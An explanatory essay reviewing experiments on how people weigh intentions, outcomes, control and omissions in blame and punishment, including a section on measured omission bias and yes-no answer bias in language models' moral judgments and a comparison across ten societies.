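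Before the roll, and before learning which die the roller had chosen, responders filled in a worksheet saying what they would do for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Hindsight bias could hardly affect their answers, since the die had not yet been rolled. The worksheet also put lucky and unlucky rollers side by side, the arrangement in which most people gave the two strawberry farmers equal blame.

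Thirty pairs played this version. Five responders gave the roller $9 whatever happened. Eleven responded only to the outcome, 14 responded to both the outcome and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice of die. On average, a stingy outcome cost the roller $4.29 compared with a fair one, while choosing the selfish die cost her $1.47.

Compared with rollers who chose the fair die and got a fair result, those who chose the fair die but got a stingy result did an estimated $3.82 worse, while those who chose the selfish die but got a fair result did only $0.86 worse. Responders were therefore harder on accidents than on failed attempts, the reverse of the usual pattern in experiments with stories.

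Most responders appear to have understood the odds, since 28 of the 30 explained their guess about which die the roller would choose by referring to the die's most likely result. Cushman and colleagues also looked separately at the 14 who had clearly taken the die into account. Those responders still penalised a stingy roll of the fair die by $4.18 and a fair roll of the selfish die by $1.85.

### A roller with no choice

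Responders may have been evening out the money rather than holding the roller responsible. If the roller ends up with $10 and the responder with nothing, subtracting from the roller's total narrows the gap whether or not she is at fault. To measure this effect, the researchers had another 30 pairs play with a single die on which all three results were equally likely. The roller no longer had a choice, but a stingy result still cost her $2.17 compared with a fair one.

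That accounts for about half of the $4.29. The other $2.12, which Cushman and colleagues call the control effect, appeared only when the roller had picked the die. They think people hold someone accountable for a result she partly controlled, even if she was trying to avoid it.

In a third version, with 30 more pairs, the roller decided how to divide the money. Keeping all of it cost her $5.77 compared with an even split. The three separate effects (selfish intention, unequal shares and control) add up to $5.76, although the paper gives the total as $5.83. The close match is partly luck, because the standard error of the $5.77 is more than a dollar.

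The control effect also shows that part of the harsh treatment of accidents was a reaction to unequal shares. Without that part, a stingy outcome cost the roller $2.12, not much more than the $1.47 for choosing the selfish die. Readers of a story about a burned hand have no share of their own to compare with Jenny's, which may be one reason they are harder on failed attempts.

Responders treated generosity differently. They gave a roller about $2.50 more for a generous result than for a fair one, whether or not she had chosen the die, and did not detectably reward her for choosing the generous die. The researchers suggest that people feel a need to change harmful behaviour but not behaviour that is already good enough.

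### Fining a partner or leaving

Someone with an unsatisfactory partner can try to improve the partner's behaviour with rewards and punishments, which biologists and psychologists call partner control, or find a new partner, which they call partner choice. Martin and Cushman (2015) adapted the dice game to compare the two in *To Punish or to Leave*.

The stake was now $4 and there were two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the roller everything and a one-third chance of an even split, and the fair die had the reverse odds. One group of 31 responders could add or subtract up to $2, again at no cost, and the experimenters applied these decisions one time in twelve. Another 31 could decide whether to play a second round with the same roller or switch to a new one.

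| Responders who... | Could add or subtract money | Could change partner |
|---|---|---|
| took the choice of die into account | 14 (45%) | 24 (77%) |
| took the outcome into account | 14 (45%) | 8 (26%) |
| responded the same way every time | 12 (39%) | 3 (10%) |

Some responders considered both the die and the outcome, so they are counted twice. Of those who could change partners, 20 considered only the die.

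The drop from 14 to 8 matters most for explaining why people punish accidents, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance (p = .18). Martin and Cushman found a clear difference in sensitivity to outcomes, 74% against 29%, when they excluded everyone who had responded uniformly. They had some reason to do this, since nine of the 12 uniform responders in the first group always gave the roller the full $2, and most of those nine said they just wanted to help someone at no cost to themselves. But the exclusion removes 12 people from one group and only 3 from the other, and nobody knows how those 12 would have chosen a partner. The difference in sensitivity to intentions, by contrast, is significant with everyone included and disappears after the exclusion.

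Rollers had also filled in the worksheet as if they were responders. When the researchers added the rollers' answers, bringing the total to 116 people, both differences were significant with or without the uniform responders. This supports the result, although half of the combined answers were hypothetical choices.

The two groups differed in their incentives as well as in how they could respond. Only those choosing a partner had a second round, so only they had a financial reason to care how the roller would behave next. In a pilot study, the researchers gave the other group a second round too, but almost nobody rewarded or punished, because participants feared that the roller would retaliate.

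Rollers behaved differently too. Of those who faced possible fines, 23 out of 28 chose the selfish die, compared with 13 out of 27 of those whose partner could leave. The fines were too small to make a fairer choice more profitable. The selfish die earned a roller 67 cents more on average, while even the most determined responder could change the roller's expected earnings by only 33 cents. But losing a partner carried no financial penalty, so rollers who faced that possibility may have disliked the thought of rejection. Or the small fines may have made the game feel like a matter of money and weakened the other rollers' wish to be fair.

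Research with children supports the distinction between partner choice and punishment. In *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children’s Partner Choice Versus Punishment*, Martin, Leddy and colleagues (2022) showed cartoon stories to 166 children aged four to nine. The children considered intentions at an earlier age when choosing partners than when deciding on punishment, especially for failed attempts.

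### Punishing to teach

Martin and Cushman explain the difference by what each response is useful for. To choose a partner, people need to predict how she will behave, and what she was trying to do last time is a better guide than how it turned out. Punishment is useful if it changes what someone does next. A person who harms others by accident may not know that she is doing it, or may not have tried very hard to avoid it, and she can learn from a penalty to be more careful. So punishing an accident can be useful even when everyone knows it was an accident.

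This account explains why the same people might fine a roller for a bad roll without wanting to leave her. If a bad roll just put responders in a worse mood, or made the roller seem greedier than she was, it should also have made them keener to switch partners. The account also fits the control effect, because trying to teach someone who has no influence over the result would be pointless. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people who punished a partner for cheating later trusted him as much as a partner who had always cooperated, as if they expected the lesson to have worked.

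The difficulty is the roller who chose the fair die. In the two-dice game she had already picked the better option, so she had nothing to learn. She and the responder were anonymous, and those who could fine her would not play with her again. If a fine taught her anything, it might be that there was no point in being fair. (Fines for stingy results do fall more often on people who keep choosing the selfish die, which matters for the design of rewards.)

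Martin and Cushman raise this objection themselves. They reply that people punish because they want to get even, without thinking about teaching. Evolution, culture or experience has shaped this desire in settings where people met repeatedly and could usually do better next time, and it persists in the laboratory even where it serves no purpose. A crude urge can still be better than careful calculation, partly because it saves time and effort and is harder to exploit. A stubborn partner could refuse to learn until a calculating punisher gave up, but he couldn't discourage someone who would punish him regardless.

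Some independent evidence supports this reply. Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) report in *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* that people punish with surprisingly little regard for whether it works, yet adjust their own behaviour carefully when others punish them. In an experiment in *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, some participants expected to find out whether the person they punished felt regret and meant to behave better. This expectation made no detectable difference to how they punished.

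These findings suggest that people don't consciously punish in order to teach. They don't show that the urge to punish exists because it teaches. The reply makes that claim hard to test, because any penalty that could teach something counts as support and any other counts as a misfire. A similar problem arises with a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray) in which players sometimes made mistakes. They had plenty of chances to teach each other, yet they responded overwhelmingly to intentions. Martin and Cushman suggest that the players were treating the game as a matter of partner choice. They may be right, but the account would be more convincing if it predicted which kind of response people will give.

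Even if the account is correct, it doesn't follow that people who cause accidents deserve punishment. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that ordinary people and policymakers would do well to notice the habit of punishing outcomes and ask whether focusing on intent might be fairer.

### The doctor who chose well

If punishment is for teaching, people should punish less when the agent could not have acted differently. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can’t be controlled*, tested this with stories. In one, a doctor chooses between two treatments for a patient with hearing problems, one with a 66% chance of curing the patient and the other with a 33% chance. If the treatment fails, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper, so he has a selfish reason to choose the worse one.

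In one version he chooses the better treatment. In the other, he finds out while deciding that the patient is allergic to the medicine used in the worse treatment, so he has to use the better one. Either way, the patient does not recover. The first doctor has shown good intentions, while the second may have been about to choose the paper over the patient. Yet participants assigned the first doctor slightly more punishment. Across four such stories, average punishment was 2.93 for agents who had a choice and 2.43 for those who had none, on a scale from 1 (no punishment) to 9.

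The researchers found the same pattern in three further experiments. In one, the alternative treatment was a placebo that could not have cured the patient, so participants could not have thought that a different choice would have led to his recovery. They still punished the doctor 0.30 points more when he had a choice.

In the last experiment, participants rated either punishment or moral character. Those who rated punishment were again harder on agents who had a choice, but those who rated character thought better of them:

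| Average rating | Had a choice | Had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment (1 = none, 9 = extreme) | 2.53 | 2.18 |
| Character (1 = great, 9 = horrible) | 3.23 | 3.99 |

Martin and Cushman argue that a general bias can't explain this. If the bad result had made the doctor who had a choice seem more malicious, participants would also have thought worse of his character. Participants did rate agents who had a choice as having contributed more to the harm, and the researchers think this explains the extra punishment.

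The argument has some force, but it doesn't show that outcomes have no effect on character judgments. In a pilot study, bad outcomes also lowered character ratings, though less than bad choices did. The doctor's good choice may have outweighed that effect. A bias would still not explain why having a choice increased his punishment.

The effects are small, between about 0.3 and 0.5 points, and the average ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so participants hardly wanted to punish these doctors. Like the roller with the fair die, the first doctor had a choice and made the right one, so punishment could only teach him a bad lesson. The experiments therefore support the claim that punishment depends on control, but they don't show that it does so because punishment teaches.

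### Accidental contributions

In both dice games, punishing was free, and the responders who could punish played only once. Liddell and Kruschke (2014), in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, studied punishment that cost the punisher something, in a game that lasted dozens of rounds. In each round, five players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The computer multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among them, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by contributing nothing.

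Before contributions reached the pool, the computer randomly added or removed two, three or four points. Everyone could see each player's intended and actual contributions. One of the five players was a real participant and the other four were computer programs, though the researchers told participants only that the other players might be programs.

In the first experiment, 160 students could fine other players by giving up a quarter of a point for each point they took away. Their fines depended more on actual contributions than on intended ones. In the second, 351 students could either fine a player or exclude her from the game. Their fines again depended more on actual contributions, while their decisions to exclude depended more on intended ones. These results match the two-dice game and make it less likely that the earlier result arose only because punishment was free or because just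 one group had a second round.

Participants may have fined players for failing to allow for accidents. Someone who knows she may lose four points can contribute extra to be safe, so a low contribution could show a lack of care. Liddell and Kruschke tested this explanation in a third experiment, with 258 students. In one version, the computer left a player's contribution alone half the time and replaced it with a random number from 0 to 10 the other half. Contributing extra could not protect a player from an unlucky draw, but fines depended on actual contributions about as much as before.

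This rules out one way of blaming players for carelessness, but it also poses a problem for the teaching account. When the computer had replaced a player's contribution, she had no control over the result, so people punishing to teach should have disregarded it. In the dice game, outcomes had a much smaller effect when the roller had no control. A defender of the account could point out that these players' choices still counted in half the rounds, but participants could usually see when a low contribution was due only to the computer.

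The same experiment tested whether people stop punishing when it doesn't work. Two of the programs raised their contributions after a fine, and the other two kept contributing little regardless. Participants were more likely to exclude the unresponsive programs. For one typical combination of contributions and earnings, an unresponsive program's chance of exclusion was about 25 percentage points higher and its chance of a fine about 17 points lower. Liddell and Kruschke conclude that people adapt their punishments to what works. The evidence for this is good for exclusion, where 99% of the combinations they examined pointed in the expected direction, but much weaker for fines, where only 51% did. Participants may therefore have kept fining much as before while also excluding the unresponsive programs.

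Liddell continued this research with cost-free penalties and marks against a player's reputation. In *Punishment in Public Goods Games* (2018), he concluded that punishers give outcomes more weight than intentions "only in specific, narrow circumstances".

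## The vaccine and the tennis player: harm by action and by omission

The roller in the dice game always acts, because she has to pick and roll a die. People can also let harm happen by doing nothing, and others usually judge them less severely for this than for causing the same harm by acting. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias. They also use the term for choices, because people often prefer to do nothing when both acting and not acting could hurt someone. Calling the tendency a bias implies that it is a mistake, which many philosophers dispute.

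### A vaccine that kills fewer than it saves

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would protect every child from the disease, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the ones who would have died of the disease. The students gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 children at which the government should still make vaccination compulsory. Any number below ten would mean fewer dead children. Yet 23% of the students would accept none, and another 57% gave a number between one and eight. Only 9% would accept nine or more.

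Some of them may simply have disliked compulsion. But Ritov and Baron asked the same students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. This time 47% accepted nine deaths, and 68% accepted more deaths than they had before. Much of the reluctance therefore came from the thought of killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

In a second experiment, the disease again killed 10 in 10,000. Students gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child or support a law requiring vaccination.

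| What students read about the vaccine | Own child (average, per 10,000) | Law (average, per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Its side effects kill some children | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Its side effects can kill only 1% of children, and nobody can tell which | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, but because of a chemical in those children's bodies | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| It has no side effects, but sometimes fails to prevent the disease | 7.1 | 6.8 |

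A vaccinated child with a 6 in 10,000 chance of dying is in the same danger whether the risk comes from the vaccine's side effects or from its failure to prevent the disease. The students were still more willing to accept the risk of failure. They were also less willing to vaccinate when they knew that some children were especially vulnerable, even though they couldn't find out whether their own child was one of them. Ritov and Baron suggest that people put off acting when they notice they lack information, even if they can't get it.

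Many of the reasons students gave in a pilot study were about responsibility. One wrote that she would feel more responsible if her child died of the vaccine than if he died without it, and added, "sounds strange, I know".

Ritov and Baron write that most of their participants showed no bias. This is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which four in five students would not accept as many as nine deaths from the vaccine, unless many of those students had other reasons, such as a dislike of compulsion.

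### Too many numbers

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether studies like this are evidence of a general bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises the main objections. One is that vaccination is a complicated moral problem, and people may have fixed beliefs about risking a child's life that have little to do with acting or not acting. Another is that asking people to balance one death rate against another may confuse them, and asking whether they would vaccinate would be simpler.

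Some of Ritov and Baron's own data support the complaint about numbers. They excluded four of the 28 students in the second experiment because those students' answers showed that they had misunderstood the task. Some of the four had been more willing to vaccinate when the vaccine was more dangerous. In another experiment, 40 students wrote how many children in 100,000 the disease would have to kill before they would vaccinate. For a vaccine that killed 10, the average answer was 2,584. A few very high answers can produce an average like that, so it is a poor guide to what a typical student thought.

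However, confusion about numbers doesn't easily explain why the same students accepted more deaths when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died anyway, since the method of answering was the same for both questions. The objection casts more doubt on the size of the bias in these experiments than on its existence.

### The house dressing

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used a simpler case, with no probabilities to weigh. John will play Ivan Lendl, a far better player, in the final of his tennis club's tournament. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. If Ivan eats the dressing, he will probably be up half the night with a stomach ache.

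In one ending, John recommends the house dressing and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing, although he knows that a warning would change Ivan's mind. In both endings John wants the same thing, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins the match, so they differ only in how the harm comes about.

The researchers gave 57 students several endings side by side and asked them to rate John's immorality on a 100-point scale. Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral. The students responded similarly to a story about Ellen, who sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver. Thirty-nine (68%) thought it less immoral for her to say nothing to the police than to lie to them. Among students who made a distinction in either story, the average difference was about 28 points.

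The result of John's plan mattered much less. Only eight students thought him worse if he won the match than if Ivan won anyway. This fits the finding that most people judge lucky and unlucky agents alike when they compare them directly. Many more people still distinguish between acting and not acting when they compare the two directly.

But John's silence is weaker evidence of a bad intention than his recommendation, because someone who keeps quiet when a rival makes a convenient mistake might never have encouraged it. So in a second experiment, Spranca and colleagues told 36 students that John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it without being asked. Thirty-three of them said that John's intention was the same as in the case where he recommended it. Ten of those 33 still thought the recommendation was more immoral, and none thought the silence was.

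Ten out of 33 is about 30%, much less than 65%, so inferred intention may explain part of the original difference. However, the researchers had also changed the form of the question and no longer said what happened to Ivan. Some people do judge John's act more harshly than his omission while believing that he had the same intention in both cases.

Jamison and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants rated John and Ellen as more immoral for acting than for keeping silent, by 0.45 and 0.47 standard deviations, and awarded the victims more compensation when they acted. Participants therefore made the distinction without seeing both endings. But they also thought that John and Ellen intended the harm less when they kept silent, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference is due to omission itself.

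*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis that combined 49 effects from 21 samples of participants, found an effect of similar size. The average difference between actions and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or fairly large. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which is a reason to trust the tennis story more than the vaccine as evidence of a general tendency. Tests for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results) gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections.

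### Did John make Ivan ill?

Many people who judge John's silence less severely say that he didn't really cause Ivan's stomach ache. Of the 26 students in the original study who showed omission bias and gave a clear answer about causes, 22 said that John played a greater part in causing the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings.

They could have been rationalising, since people also tend to see someone as more of a cause when they disapprove of what he did. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, avoided this problem with stories in which nobody does anything wrong. In one, a cord hanging from Ed's car knocks a rock off a cliff as he drives. In another, Jack is driving a car with a similar cord when he sees a rock about to fall. The cord would block the rock if he slowed down,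 but he drives on.

Twenty participants rated six such pairs of stories on scales from 1 to 7, where 1 meant that the driver had very much caused or intended the fall. They thought both the actions and the omissions were morally acceptable, but they rated the actions as stronger causes (1.80 on average, against 3.79 for omissions). They also rated the actions as more intentional, though by a smaller margin (3.02 against 3.71). So people see omissions as weaker causes even when they don't think anyone did wrong.

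If weaker causation makes omissions seem less wrong, the distinction should disappear when no harm happens, because nobody has caused anything. Cushman and Young tested this with 500 people and stories such as one about a burglar, who either knocks over a barrel or fails to stop it falling. The average wrongness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | Action | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | 5.68 | 5.51 |
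| Accidental harm | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| Failed attempt | 4.86 | 5.15 |

Participants judged actions slightly more harshly than omissions when harm happened, but not when an attempt failed. This is the predicted pattern, but the differences were small, at only 0.17 points for intended harm.

In another experiment, people in the stories caused or allowed one person's death in order to save five. The gap between actions and omissions was larger here, at 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness. The bigger gap for punishment also fits the causal explanation, because the welding stories showed that causing harm affects punishment more than wrongness. But causing harm hardly affected wrongness at all in those stories, so a gap of nearly a full point in wrongness suggests that people have some further reason for judging omissions more leniently.

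People can also judge two actions differently when both cause the same harm. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a story in which an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Participants tended to think lowering the man's score was worse, though he loses his place either way.

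### Whose fault is a dead plant?

People may also choose omissions because they expect others to condemn them less. In *The omission strategy* (2011), DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban argue that psychologists had wrongly treated the choice of omissions and the lenient judgment of omissions as a single bias, when the leniency explains the choice. Someone who wants his rival to fall ill has a reason to keep quiet rather than act, because people will think less badly of him.

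This explains John's behaviour better than a patient's. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment would prevent that but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage itself. Across all their answers, participants rated acting 16 points worse than not acting, on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference appeared whether they imagined being the patient, a doctor or a public health official. A patient who decides for himself has little reason to fear condemnation by others, though he may still expect to blame himself. The account also doesn't explain why other people are more lenient about omissions.

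One possible reason is that societies have more rules against harmful acts than rules that require people to prevent harm. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) describes how such rules can even affect what people count as a cause. If some plants die because nobody watered them, everyone in the world failed to water them, but people single out Bob as the cause if he had promised to do it.

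Handfield and colleagues also considered a practical reason for the difference. When one person drops litter on a beach and dozens fail to pick it up, punishing the person who dropped it takes less effort than punishing all the others. They tested this in a game for real money with groups of five. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of currency while another player lost 120. Two others could undo the loss by pressing green buttons, at a total cost of 40 units. A bystander could then propose fines for anyone who had pressed red or failed to press green, and the victim could accept or reject the proposal.

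In a second version, the harm needed two red presses and only one player could undo it, which made it cheaper to punish the omission. Players still tended to punish actions more, although they shifted slightly towards punishing omissions. They also punished omissions quite often. Many players thought it equally fair to punish both, and they were the most likely to do so. People seem able to treat omissions as seriously as actions when they think someone had a duty to act.

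### Is it a bias?

Baron and Hershey could show that some participants had broken their own rule, because outcomes they had called irrelevant influenced their judgments. That argument doesn't work against omission bias. The students who judged John saw both endings together and wrote down their reasons, and many openly defended the distinction between acts and omissions. Spranca and colleagues therefore define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, even if they wouldn't admit this on reflection. But someone may have the goal of never killing anybody, and refusing to give a dangerous vaccine achieves it.

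In philosophy, the doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Jonathan Bennett, on whom Spranca and colleagues rely, argued that nobody can define the difference in a way that makes it morally important. John has only a few ways of getting Ivan to eat the dressing but countless ways of not warning him, such as buttering his bread or talking about the weather. Bennett thought this was roughly the whole difference between doing and allowing, and the number of ways to bring something about clearly doesn't matter morally.

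A defender of the doctrine can suggest a better definition, on which causing harm means leaving someone worse off than if you had been absent. If Ivan orders the dressing himself, he would have been ill even if John had stayed at home. If he orders it because John recommends it, he is worse off for having met John. We can reasonably demand that other people not make our lives worse, but it is more controversial to demand that they make them better. Everyone fails to prevent a great deal of harm every day, and if this were as bad as causing it, a person who spent money on a holiday instead of giving it to a famine charity would be little better than a killer.

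Spranca and colleagues find this doctrine suspiciously convenient, since it excuses people from helping others. They also object that philosophers who defend it rely on intuitions about particular cases, which may be biased too. Both points are fair, but neither refutes the doctrine. A convenient belief can still be true, and the view that only consequences matter also rests on intuitions.

Ritov and Baron's best argument is about risk. Suppose you must either kill five people in a population or let ten die, and nobody knows who they will be. Each person is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone has reason to want you to act.

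"Bias" seems the right word when a parent is deciding whether to vaccinate one child. The doctrine of doing and allowing protects people from being sacrificed for others, but here the same child faces both risks, and refusing the vaccine exposes him to the larger one. The parent may feel worse if the vaccine kills him than if the disease does, but as Ritov and Baron point out, it would be selfish to increase a child's danger to spare oneself regret.

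Vaccination is less obviously right when the programme is compulsory. Judged in advance, the programme lowers every child's risk of death, but it kills some children who would otherwise have lived, and their parents had no say. Someone who objects to this may be making a moral claim about consent rather than misjudging the risk.

The doctrine gives less support to the distinction in John's case than it may seem to. Its defenders mainly want to limit how much people must give up to help others, and John would have given up only his chance of winning by a trick if he had warned Ivan. He also wanted Ivan to be ill. A defender can therefore accept that John's silence was about as bad as his recommendation would have been. One student thought John equally immoral in both cases but said that he had "less blood on his hands" when he kept quiet. This resembles Zimmerman's view that luck can change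 what someone is responsible for without changing how blameworthy he is.

### Language models and the injured deer

People now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that these models show a stronger omission bias than people do. Their study, as described in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), used 13 dilemmas, each in two versions, with the results of acting and doing nothing swapped. A model counted as biased only if it chose to do nothing in both versions.

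Lee and colleagues built a larger test in the same way. In one of their dilemmas, a deer is badly injured and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In one version the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether to have him kill the deer. In the other he is about to kill it, and the model is asked whether to stop him. A model that prioritizes ending the deer's suffering should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, while a model that prioritizes keeping the deer alive should do the opposite. A model that answers no to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, merely by leaving things as they were.

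They put 218 such pairs to eight models:

| Model | Did nothing both times | Acted both times | Favoured the same result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
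| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. The bias fell when the researchers prompted models to consider moral principles before answering, but sometimes this was because a model had started to act in both versions.

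These rates overstate how often omission bias appears in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the 218 pairs where the philosophers favoured opposite results. Omission bias averaged about 30% on those pairs and about 17% on a random sample of the full set. The study had no human participants, so it can't confirm that models are more biased than people.

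A more serious problem is that doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would seem to prefer inaction. Cheung and his co-authors also found that models often give the same answer, yes or no, whether they are asked if they approve of something or if they oppose it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigated this with 20 dilemmas and ten newer models.

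Huang varied the wording of the question, the order of the possible answers and their labels, and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest overall yes-no bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring whichever answer came last. Once Huang had balanced these effects, the model had no clear tendency to approve or disapprove. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without extended reasoning, had almost no overall yes-no bias but strongly tended to approve of whatever the question proposed (0.42). Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, showed only small effects of every kind.

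Huang didn't compare actions with omissions or test the models in the table, so it is unclear how much of those models' apparent omission bias comes from a tendency to choose the word "no", and whether the newest models have the bias at all. A better test would let models state their decisions in their own words. Huang tried this for the approval questions, using other models to classify the answers. Classifiers from two different developers agreed 99.3% of the time.

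### What the stomach ache leaves out

If a label recorded only Ivan's stomach ache, John would get the same mark for recommending the dressing as for keeping quiet. Spranca and colleagues might not object, since they think the two are equally bad. But John would also get that mark if he had kept quiet because he had never heard of Ivan's allergy. Someone who watched the dinner couldn't tell whether he knew about it either. An action at least gives a judge some behaviour to examine, whereas an omission may be bad only because of what the person knew and wanted at the time.

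A judge also can't tell from the stomach ache whose silence to blame. The waiter said nothing about the pepper, and neither did anyone at the next table. To decide which of them failed Ivan, the judge needs to know who knew about the allergy and whose job it was to speak up. Likewise, if an AI assistant's user falls ill from taking two medicines that are dangerous together, the illness doesn't show whether the assistant recommended the combination, noticed the danger and said nothing, or had no way of knowing about the second medicine.

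Human judges can account for these differences in their labels, but the labels may also reproduce the judges' leniency towards omissions, whether or not it is justified. A judge also cannot detect omission bias from a single result. If a model leaves the deer alone and it lives, the choice may reflect a preference for the deer's survival or for doing nothing. To tell which, the judge needs to know what the model would have done if the friend had already been about to kill the deer.

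## One set of stories in ten societies

Most of the experiments described so far had participants in the United States, Britain or Germany. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented one set of stories to 322 people in ten societies. The two Western ones were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. The other eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Martu of Australia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, the Tsimane' of Bolivia and the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

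### Theft, poison, a blow and a forbidden food

In the four stories, a man takes someone else's bag, poisons a village's water, hits someone in the face or eats a forbidden food. Each participant heard all four, each with different information about the man's reasons. In one story he acted on purpose, and in another by accident (he mistook the bag for his own, for example). The other two didn't mention his intention. In one of these he had a motive for the act, such as seeing that the bag held valuables, and in the other he had a motive against it, such as seeing that the bag held nothing worth taking. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished or rewarded, and what other people would think of him.

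The motives made about as much difference as the plain statements, so the researchers combined the two into "high intent" and "low intent". The man does the deed in every story, so the study measures how far an innocent intention softens a judgment. Because it includes no failed attempts, it can't directly show how much harsher a bad outcome makes the judgment.

Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. Someone with a 50% chance of calling an accident bad would have about an 83% chance of calling the deliberate version bad. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for eating a forbidden food.

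The average hides large differences between places. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, re-analysed the data and gave the gap between high and low intent for the societies at both ends of their scale of kinship:

| Society | Kinship ties | Gap in severity (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Storozhnitsa | Loosest | 1.80 |
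| Los Angeles | Loosest | 1.35 |
| Sursurunga | Tightest | 0.85 |
| Yasawa | Tightest | 0.08 |

On Yasawa, whether the man had meant to do it made almost no difference to how people judged him. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect of intent among the Himba either.

Ratings of badness, punishment and reputation were closely correlated, unlike the ratings of wrongness and punishment in Cushman's experiments. This may be because everyone in this study answered all three questions about each story on similar scales.

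A second set of stories gave a man various reasons for hitting someone. Self-defence and necessity (he had to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire) made the blow much more acceptable in nearly every society, including Yasawa. Insanity and honest mistakes also made it much more acceptable in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but made no difference on Yasawa. In Shultz's terms, Yasawans accepted justifications but not excuses. A bystander can see a fire or a knife but has to infer a mistaken belief, so judging necessity or self-defence may not require thinking about the man's mind, although Curtin and colleagues assume that all these cases do.

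### Opacity of mind

Yasawa is in a region where anthropologists have described a norm they call opacity of mind. People who follow it hold that nobody can really know what others think, or that speculating about it is improper. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, adults correct children who mention somebody's feelings and direct them to what anyone can see, such as crying instead of sadness. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes legal disputes among the Ku Waru, also of Papua New Guinea, in which speakers almost never attributed a particular thought to anyone and argued that only God could know a person's reasons.

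These people can infer what others think and feel as well as anyone can. Bosavi adults correct children for mentioning feelings, so the children evidently do it without being taught. The norm can't fully explain the results, because anthropologists report it mainly from the Pacific and the Himba live in southern Africa.

Curtin and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that people pay less attention to intentions where clans and extended families organise most of life. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. The two clans can agree on who died, but they will disagree about whether he meant to do it. A rule that counts only the death gives them less to fight about. The gap between judgments of high-intent and low-intent acts was smaller in societies with tighter kinship ties, for every story except the forbidden food. But this is a correlation across ten societies, and it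 leaves much unexplained, since the Sursurunga and the Yasawans have the tightest kinship ties in the sample yet differ widely in how much weight they give to intentions.

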